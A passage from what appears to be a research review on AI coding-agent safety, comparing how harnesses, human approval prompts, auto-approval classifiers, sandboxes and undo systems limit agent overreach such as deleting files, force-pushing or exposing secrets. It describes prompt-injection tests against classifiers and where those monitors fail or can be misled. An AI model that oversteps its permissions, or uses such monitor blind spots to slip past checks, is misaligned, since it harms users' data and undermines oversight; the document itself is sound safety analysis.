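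The first comparison also uses the two most extreme of the 14 pairings, which tends to exaggerate the gap because extreme results are partly luck. The half-point difference between 34.4 and 33.9 is too small to be informative, because success rates varied by several points when Bai and colleagues repeated the runs. The language model that judged success also disagreed with a rule-based check in about one run in ten.

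### Why the largest harness effect depends on one harness

Another approach is to test every pairing of harness and model. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SNARE* with four harnesses and five models, running each pairing 500 times on ordinary coding tasks. The tasks involved no attacker, but the researchers added mild pressure, such as text that nudges the agent to do more than it should. They counted a run as overreach if the agent did something the scenario marked as off limits, such as copying live passwords into a file, or added or deleted any file without being asked.

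| Overreach | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 19.6% | 5.4% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 11.2% | 6.4% | 25.8% | 23.0% | 14.0% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 11.0% | 4.8% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 42.8% | 22.6% | 25.2% | 57.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% |

The overall rate is 19.5 per cent, very close to the 19.2 per cent that Zhang and colleagues found, but this is a coincidence. The SNARE software steers runs towards the scenarios that most often provoke overreach, so the rate depends on how strongly it steers them. The steering also gave different pairings different mixtures of scenarios.

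Qu and colleagues attribute 56.1 per cent of the explained variation in their grid to the harness, 20.8 per cent to the model and 23.1 per cent to particular combinations of the two. They conclude that the harness dominates. Much of that result comes from OpenHands, whose average is more than twice that of any other harness.

A simple calculation squares the differences between each harness's average rate and the overall average, does the same for the models, and assigns the remaining variation to the combinations of harness and model. Across the whole SNARE grid, the harness accounts for 57 per cent of the variation, close to the published figure. Without OpenHands, the harness's share falls to 9 per cent and the model's rises to 50 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to three published grids.

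| Grid | Harness | Model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues' SNARE, all four harnesses | 57% | 17% | 26% |
| The same, without OpenHands | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| Bai and colleagues, four models in three harnesses | 19% | 66% | 16% |
| Feng and colleagues, seven models in five harnesses | 1% | 92% | 6% |
| The same, without the two weakest models | 5% | 80% | 15% |

Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding. In the grid from Feng and colleagues, each pairing's score covers only the tasks whose twins it completed, so the pairings are scored on slightly different sets of tasks.

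The share of the variation in harm that a study attributes to the model depends as much on which models it compares as on which harnesses. Feng and colleagues included Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that did harm on about 94 per cent of tasks, alongside Qwen3.8-Max, which averaged 25 per cent. With a range that wide, the model was bound to account for a large share of the variation. A study of four similar models in very different harnesses will attribute a large share to the harness instead, and neither result is wrong.

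OpenHands's high rate on SNARE may be partly due to the scoring. Any unrequested file counts against the agent, so a harness that encourages the model to write scratch files, such as small test scripts, would score badly even if a user wouldn't mind them. In Zhang and colleagues' matched task pairs, OpenHands had the lowest overreach of the three harnesses. The SNARE result is good evidence that the choice of harness can matter a great deal on a particular test, but weak evidence that OpenHands is more dangerous in general.

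### A study that found almost no effect of the scaffold

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used more data than any of the SNARE, HarnessRisk or banking experiments and seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It put six leading models through four safety tests, on bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds. One had the model reason in a loop, another used several cooperating agents, and the third, "map-reduce", split a question into parts and combined the answers. Across 60,112 scored answers, the type of scaffold explained 0.5 per cent of the variation, and the choice of test explained 15.1 per cent.

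The clash arises mainly because these scaffolds rearranged questions and carried out no actions. The model produced answers for a scorer to mark and could not delete a file or send an email. The experiment therefore left out much of what a coding harness does, such as offering a shell or choosing which files the agent can reach.

Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points because it usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the models working on the parts received an open-ended question. Gringras found that changing the format from multiple choice to open-ended could by itself move a score by 5 to 20 points on the same items. Part of that shift comes from scoring the two formats by different methods. The drop shows that safety scores can depend on test format, but it is little evidence about whether a harness makes an agent more likely to wipe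 a disk.

The percentages also have different denominators. Gringras's 0.5 per cent is a share of the variation among all the answers, most of which neither the scaffold nor the choice of test explains. SNARE's 56.1 per cent is a share of only the variation that the harness and the model together explain, which is roughly a tenth of the variation among single runs. On a denominator closer to Gringras's, the harness in SNARE explains about 6 per cent, which is still more than ten times Gringras's figure but far less than a hundred times.

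Averaging across models also hides some of the effect. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. These changes nearly cancel in an average, much as those in Grok 4.5 and MiniMax M3 would. Gringras concludes that testers need to check each configuration, as Bai and colleagues and Huyut also recommend.

Even when agents can act, however, the choice of harness may make little difference. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could post, delete and send, yet the averages for the three harnesses were within 1.6 points of each other. Huyut cites a test of coding agents that found nearly identical rates of harmful violations in three harnesses. Whether the choice matters also depends on how the harnesses differ.

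### The checks that the experiments left out

In several of these experiments, the researchers removed the part of the harness that stops harmful proposals. Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code with its permission checks off, and Codex without approvals or its built-in sandbox, inside disposable containers. They note that their rates do not describe either product with its stronger safeguards on. Zhang and colleagues kept every forbidden action technically possible to see whether the agent would hold back by itself. In Huyut's simulated bank, a forbidden action always succeeded unless the reviewer blocked it.

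These choices set the pass rate in the formula for lasting harm at or near 1, as the testers' open networks did. A harness can then affect the result mainly through the instructions, tools and text that shape the model's proposals. GLM-5.3 in Codex suggests this effect can be large. But a designer can prevent harm most directly by having the harness refuse the call, so experiments that switch the refusals off will understate how much the harness could contribute.

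Two experiments added protection without changing the model. Huyut's reviewer removed a third of the violations. Do and colleagues gave agents written guidelines and purpose-built tools, and average misbehaviour fell by 52 per cent in smolagents and 32 per cent in OpenHands, while the agents completed more of their tasks. The researchers argue that better prompting alone would not have worked, because the agents were misusing the tools they had. Because the agents received both guidelines and new tools, the overall reductions do not show how much each contributed.

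The grids also don't measure the last factor, whether the harm would have lasted. Most of the researchers started each run from a fresh copy of the environment, so the results don't distinguish an overwritten file that had a backup from one that didn't. The rates are therefore most relevant to someone who runs an agent in a bypass mode and keeps no copies. For someone whose harness asks before each command, the rates are closer to a forecast of how many bad requests a person or classifier will have to refuse.

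## Studies of people approving agent actions

Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous request and published the results in August 2026, in the post that announced auto mode as Claude Code's default.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because the command never ran.

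The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

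If a tester and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the classifier alone. In the formula for lasting harm, the pass rate was about 0.86 for people and 0.11 for the classifier. Of the 20 harmful proposals in the earlier invented example, reviewers like these testers would let about 17 run, and the classifier about 2.

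Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command. If hasty testers also got through more prompts, some of the decline would reflect haste rather than tiredness. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

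Some features of the test probably made people look worse than they are. The code wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose and were less likely to recognise an important folder by its name. They could also reasonably, and correctly, assume that nothing in a test environment would do real damage.

Other features of the study may have inflated the classifier's score. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions the company considers dangerous, then tested it on commands the company considered clearly dangerous. The swapped commands were also unrelated to anything the tester had asked for, whereas an agent that overreaches is usually trying to finish the task. A checker that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands auto mode or the testers refused in this study. Nor does it say how many different dangerous commands it used,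 and if there were only a few, the 89 per cent measures only how the classifier handles those.

Even a large correction for these problems would not close a gap of 75 points. The study is strong evidence that people who click through prompts on unfamiliar work stop very little, but it is a poor guide to how well an engineer protects her own database. Anthropic accepts part of this. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) says the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

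### What approval rates and settings show

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. In March the company put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic sees such a high rate as a sign that many people click reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe commands.

The approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. In the invented example, one call in 500 was harmful, so a reviewer who refused all the harmful calls and no others would approve 99.8 per cent. Users who approve 97 per cent refuse about fifteen times as many calls as that reviewer would, but they may still be refusing the wrong ones. Researchers can measure how attentive users are only if they know which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its controlled study.

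Users may refuse the 3 per cent mostly for reasons other than danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 per cent). Only 34 per cent said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

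Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely. They may, but rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better one, and people can disagree with a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same because a Python program can do whatever a shell command can. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages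 of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost free use of the shell.

Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Those sessions contribute no prompts to the 97 per cent approval rate, so the rate doesn't show what users would have done in them if asked.

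Independent surveys also show that many people approve agent actions without looking closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 per cent of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved its actions without close review, against 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review would not catch a deleted database, because the deletion leaves no trace in the finished code. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved without close review, against 43 per cent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often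 and how long people had used agents. Knowing about such problems is unlikely to make people careless, so something else about those developers, such as the kind of work they give to agents, may explain the gap. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that publicising cases like PocketOS will make people read their prompts.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third (33.6 per cent) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

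Both surveys rely on self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. Some of this inattention is reasonable, though. Several interviewees paid less attention because they ran the agent in an isolated environment, where a bad command could do less damage. Skimming prompts there may be a better decision than reading every prompt on a machine that stores passwords.

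### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At severity 7 or above, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. The share was also higher for manual approval at every other severity Anthropic tested.

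These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. The published percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. The comparison would favour auto mode if the systems flagged both kinds of session at the same rate, but Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

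Including every session does not remove the problem that users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes by hand, so users who follow that advice will do their most dangerous work under manual approval. Production-level harm would then be more common there even if human reviewers were excellent. A harmful command may also have run under "manual approval" without a person seeing it, because about half of command-line users have rules that let some commands skip the prompt. The result fits the controlled study, but it adds less support than the two figures suggest.

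### Rules that users write in advance

If people are poor at judging requests one by one, they might do better deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which covered email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

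Yan compared three designs:

- 34 people approved or refused every action
- 44 people decided only the 10 actions that a model had picked out for them, which included all 7 overreach actions
- 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), and then decided whatever their rules left open

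Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data. The people who wrote rules approved overreach most often. The table shows the share of prompts participants approved for each overreach action.

| Overreach action | Asked about everything | Asked about the model's selection | Asked where their own rules said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
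| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column overstates the difference, because people who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts to refuse. In that group, 60 per cent of all 245 overreach actions went ahead, still more than in the other two groups. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that decided everything was statistically reliable.

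Participants usually left the decision until the agent asked, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Only 15 overreach actions went ahead because a rule allowed them, while participants approved another 133 when prompted. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without blocking any required action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know this when they set the rule, and keeping the choice open may have seemed prudent.

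Yan's experiment does not show why the people with rules approved more. One guess is that they assumed a request that got through their own rules was probably fine. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar in the original randomised sample. Nothing real was at stake, and the four categories were broad. With narrower rules, such as one covering purchases above a certain amount, people might have said "never" more often.

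It is also debatable whether approving these actions was an error. A traveller may be glad of $12 insurance she forgot to request, and she authorises the purchase by approving it. Approving the deletion of the timesheet is harder to defend because the deletion would be permanent, yet 59 per cent of the rule-writers approved it when asked.

### Asking less often

Another possible remedy for fatigue is to ask the reviewer about fewer actions. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that a guard that refers more actions to the reviewer can be less safe than one that refers fewer. This result comes from a model, not from observing people, but Anthropic's figures can illustrate it. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 10 of them harmful and evenly spread, and the reviewer blocks 17 per cent of harmful requests during the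 first 50 prompts and 5 per cent after that. A guard that asks about every action stops 0.8 harmful actions on average. A guard that asks about only 20 actions, 8 of them harmful, stops about 1.4. Most of the harmful actions still run under either guard.

In Yan's experiment, people who answered 10 prompts were no more careful than people who answered 18. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result does not count against Turan's model, but it suggests that people approve overreach for reasons other than tiredness.

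One such reason is concentration on the task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary jobs to do with a compromised agent. In one job, a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's ranking of candidates. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6 per cent of participants noticed anything unusual, compared with 25 per cent when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious moment. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. The researchers tested whether people noticed deception, not whether they would refuse a command. But their alert appeared only when something was wrong, as an ideal permission prompt would, and three quarters of the people who received it still noticed nothing unusual.

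### What a click proves

An approval could show that a person accepted a harm if they saw what the command would do, could judge it and had a workable alternative. Most approvals in these studies fail at least one of these conditions.

Approval prompts usually show a command but not its effect. Zhong and colleagues cite a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Grigorev likewise approved a command without seeing what it would remove. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action's effect and, when they decided every action, refused about 60 per cent of overreaching requests, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's test. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to wording alone. For example, 7 of Yan's 18 requests were overreaching, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command each. A researcher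 could isolate the effect of wording by showing two groups the same dangerous command and giving only one group a list of the files it would delete.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line records of what changed) were less likely to approve actions without close review when those actions ran destructive commands, accessed secrets or personal data, or changed production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people read both diffs and approval prompts.

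Seeing a command is not enough if the person cannot tell whether it is safe. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73 per cent of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents do, yet 62.6 per cent sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee approved an action, but the agent did something other than what the interviewee expected. People also sometimes approve particular actions of a kind they have rejected in general. Before the simulated day in Yan's study began, participants said which actions they would never want the assistant to take. The rule-writers later received 56 prompts involving overreach that the same person had ruled out, and they approved 24 of them.

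A person who refuses a request also needs another way to get the work done. Refusing can stall a long task or lead the agent to propose another route to the same result, so Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach and not just one action. Some of their interviewees get around the problem by doing deletions themselves. For users who find neither option practical, the easiest alternative to approving everything is to switch the prompts off, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with them off. When Wu and colleagues asked what would justify more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

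In Anthropic's test, about six in seven testers approved the dangerous command, so replacing one tester with another would seldom have changed the outcome. Replacing the prompt with the classifier would have changed it in most cases. The designer's choice of check therefore mattered much more than any one tester's carelessness. People may still blame whoever clicked, but a company that has measured how little its prompts stop can foresee the harm, so it bears more of the responsibility if it still relies on them.

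## Automatic approval and undo: how they work and how often they fail

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, but no agent had proposed those commands. When Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on overreaching actions that Claude had proposed to Anthropic employees, the classifier missed about one in six. The checks that each tool call passes through explain much of this.

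### How auto mode decides

One example from Anthropic's internal incident log began when a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a Git project, and copies may exist both on the user's machine and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, the call goes through these steps:

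1. The harness checks the user's rules. A deny rule stops the command, and a narrow allow rule lets it run. Auto mode sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for every command that begins with `python`, and restores it when the user leaves the mode.
2. The harness runs read-only tools and file edits inside the project without further review. Files that configure Git, the shell or Claude Code itself are exceptions.
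3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and edits outside the project. It first gives a one-word answer, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If that answer is to allow the call, the harness runs it. Otherwise the classifier receives the same text again, with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final.
5. After a block, the harness tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer route, not a way around the block.

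Anthropic designed the classifier to block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Anthropic justifies the second step by saying that users can review edits through version control. But the harness also skips the review in a folder like the film editor's, which probably has no version history.

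The classifier's instructions have a fixed part, which Anthropic writes, and three parts that customers can change: what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. The fixed part tells the classifier to treat what the user asked for as authorised and anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. The classifier must also judge an action by what it does, not by how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to examine the script.

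### What the classifier does not receive

The harness sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or tool results. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It removes tool results because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

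Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of input. It did worse on overreaching actions when it also received the prose and tool results. It missed the fewest of these actions when it received only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

By November, Anthropic had given the classifier more context. It now receives the project's instruction file and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a report from Git on whether there is any. But it still doesn't receive the contents of a folder. Suppose the film editor had told the agent to delete `render-cache` by name. Her instruction would match the command, so even a classifier that judged consent perfectly would probably allow the deletion. Even if the agent had listed the folder and the films had appeared in the list, the harness would have removed that list before the check.

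Agents can also pass part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the model invented would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, then each of the subagent's actions, and finally its whole record. If the last review finds a problem, the actions have already run, and the harness adds a warning to the subagent's report.

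As a backstop, the harness pauses auto mode and asks the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. Users cannot change these limits. In March, scripted runs ended when they reached a limit, but now they continue. If the classifier fails to return a readable verdict, the harness refuses the call.

### Who has auto mode by default

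Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to the tutorial *Claude Code as an Autonomous Agent*. Developers initially had to turn it on with a command-line flag, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, and the change took effect on the 14th. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team the following week.

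Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for interactive sessions on every plan, including Enterprise, and for customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud. It is not the default for scripted runs or in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. An administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation, and users can choose another starting mode.

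### Error rates in the March tests

In March, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. The table shows how the first answer would have done alone and how the two stages did together.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls from employees' sessions: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

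The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the wrong blocks but more than doubles the number of overreaching actions that get through. The first stage had flagged roughly three in five of those actions before the second stage released them.

The 17 per cent figure represents only 9 of 52 actions, so its 95 per cent interval is wide, from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and compare designs, so the classifier may do somewhat worse on new cases.

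Suppose 20 of an agent's 10,000 calls are dangerous, the same proportion as in the earlier invented example. At these rates, the classifier stops about 17 dangerous calls, lets 3 run, and blocks 40 harmless ones. The first stage alone would let only about 1 dangerous call run, but it would block about 850 harmless ones. Anthropic has in effect accepted two more dangerous actions in exchange for about 800 fewer interruptions.

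A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. But in this example about 70 per cent of blocks are wrong, and most blocks would be right only if more than about 48 calls in 10,000 were dangerous. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10 per cent of session transcripts at Gusto, a software company, included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but most of those denials could be false alarms.

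### Vague consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes proposed for a shared project), and the agent attempts a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server and can destroy other people's work. The user asked for a clean-up but said nothing about overwriting history. In other misses, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of later, similar ones.

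Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but reported that the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits. The current rule requires the user to name the action and its specifics, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. The model can still misapply these instructions, and the August announcement gives no new miss rate for real overreach.

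The classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose, so when a user replies "yes, go ahead" to a proposal, it gets the reply without the proposal. The default rules now block `terraform destroy`, the command that wiped Grigorev's platform, and a bare "go ahead" should not lift that block. A user who had read the proposal carefully would have to repeat it in their own words, which is a nuisance but might make them check the target again.

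Anthropic instructs the classifier never to approve one category of action, sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user has said. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Apollo Research's retest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a project was public. Apollo then repeated the test, including a set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

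The unseen set is the better test because Anthropic could tune the classifier to the attacks it had been given. On the unseen set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic does not give the starting miss rate for this set. If it was also 12 per cent, the final rate would be about 8 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

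The 17 per cent miss rate may not have improved as much as the rate on Apollo's attacks, which fell to 7 per cent. Apollo designed those attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and they probably include fewer cases where the user had given only partial consent. Anthropic itself warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate on real work.

### Codex's Auto-review

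Codex's Auto-review covers fewer actions, since it answers only requests that would otherwise go to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

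The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic overreaching requests, which is close to auto mode's 83 per cent, given the small number of real cases behind auto mode's figure. But the 90.3 per cent applies only to requests that reach the reviewer. If 20 actions were dangerous and half of them stayed inside the sandbox, all 10 of those would run, along with about 1 of the other 10. The sandbox keeps the first 10 from changing files elsewhere and, with network access off, from sending data out. It does not protect the project, and 58 per cent of the reported harms whose scope Zhong and colleagues could determine stayed inside the project.

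Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer receives tool outputs and the messages that the agent showed the user. It can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It could list the film editor's folder and find the films, if the request reached it. But the extra context gives an attacker or a persuasive agent more ways to influence the decision. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they say it should not be treated as a security guarantee.

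An evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, compared the two products on 72 scenarios with attacks planted in the agent's material, each run 10 times. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded in 19.0 per cent of runs with Full Access and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 per cent. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in only 0.09 per cent of runs on average even with the checks off. Nearly all of Claude's advantage came from the model, so this result is not good evidence of how well the classifier works. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

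### Running the command before judging it

Both approvers judge a command mainly from text, which may not reveal what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command may remove temporary files in one folder and the source code and its Git history in another.

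Their system, Caper, proposed in October, runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated container, then runs the command there with the network off. A tracing program records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts. Caper condenses the trace into a short report, and a language model compares the report with the user's task. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

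Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way to meet a reasonable request does harm. The second extends Zhong and colleagues' work and has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks the agent to run also deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command, and blocking that version is always a mistake.

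| | SABER tasks harmed | Hidden-harm tasks harmed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

For the auto mode row, the researchers used Claude Code's own program and rules, but with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the row does not measure Anthropic's models. The comparison between the second and third rows is more useful, because they share the same agent, approving model and harness and differ only in approval method. The test design almost guarantees Caper's large lead on the hidden-harm tasks, since the researchers put the harm where a text-based approver cannot find it. The lead of about 5 points on SABER is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

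Caper's approving model needed a report of observed effects to tell hidden-harm tasks from their harmless twins; stricter judgment was not enough. Without the report, the model blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins, and harm still occurred in 17.6 per cent of the hidden-harm tasks. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it mentioned, harm fell to 3.9 per cent, but the share of harmless twins blocked did not change.

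A trial run cannot show effects outside the container. If the PocketOS agent had been running under Caper, its `curl` request would have failed because the network was off. The report would have shown an attempted connection to Railway, but not what `volumeDelete` does, so the approver would again have had to judge the command from its text. A script that waits before doing harm could also pass the trial. In the film editor's case, the report would cover the deletion, but Caper shortens long reports, so the two films might appear only as part of a total among thousands of deleted cache files.

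### Undoing changes with YoloFS

YoloFS, an experimental file system from Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, while the agent works with the changed files. The agent cannot accept its own changes, but after each command it receives a summary of the changed files and can return to an earlier snapshot.

Undo does not help once the agent has read a secret, so YoloFS also asks for permission before allowing access to sensitive locations. If nobody answers, it refuses access. Its rules apply to paths, so the agent cannot get around them by choosing a different command.

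Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 with YoloFS, 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly destroyed something. In eight of them, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it without being prompted to look for it. When a command meant to check code for errors deleted two files, for example, the agent judged this unusual for such a tool. In the other three projects, the agent accepted the damage. One deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, and the agent mentioned this but treated it as normal. The user could still restore the originals. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the harm in only one project, where it examined the program and asked before running it.

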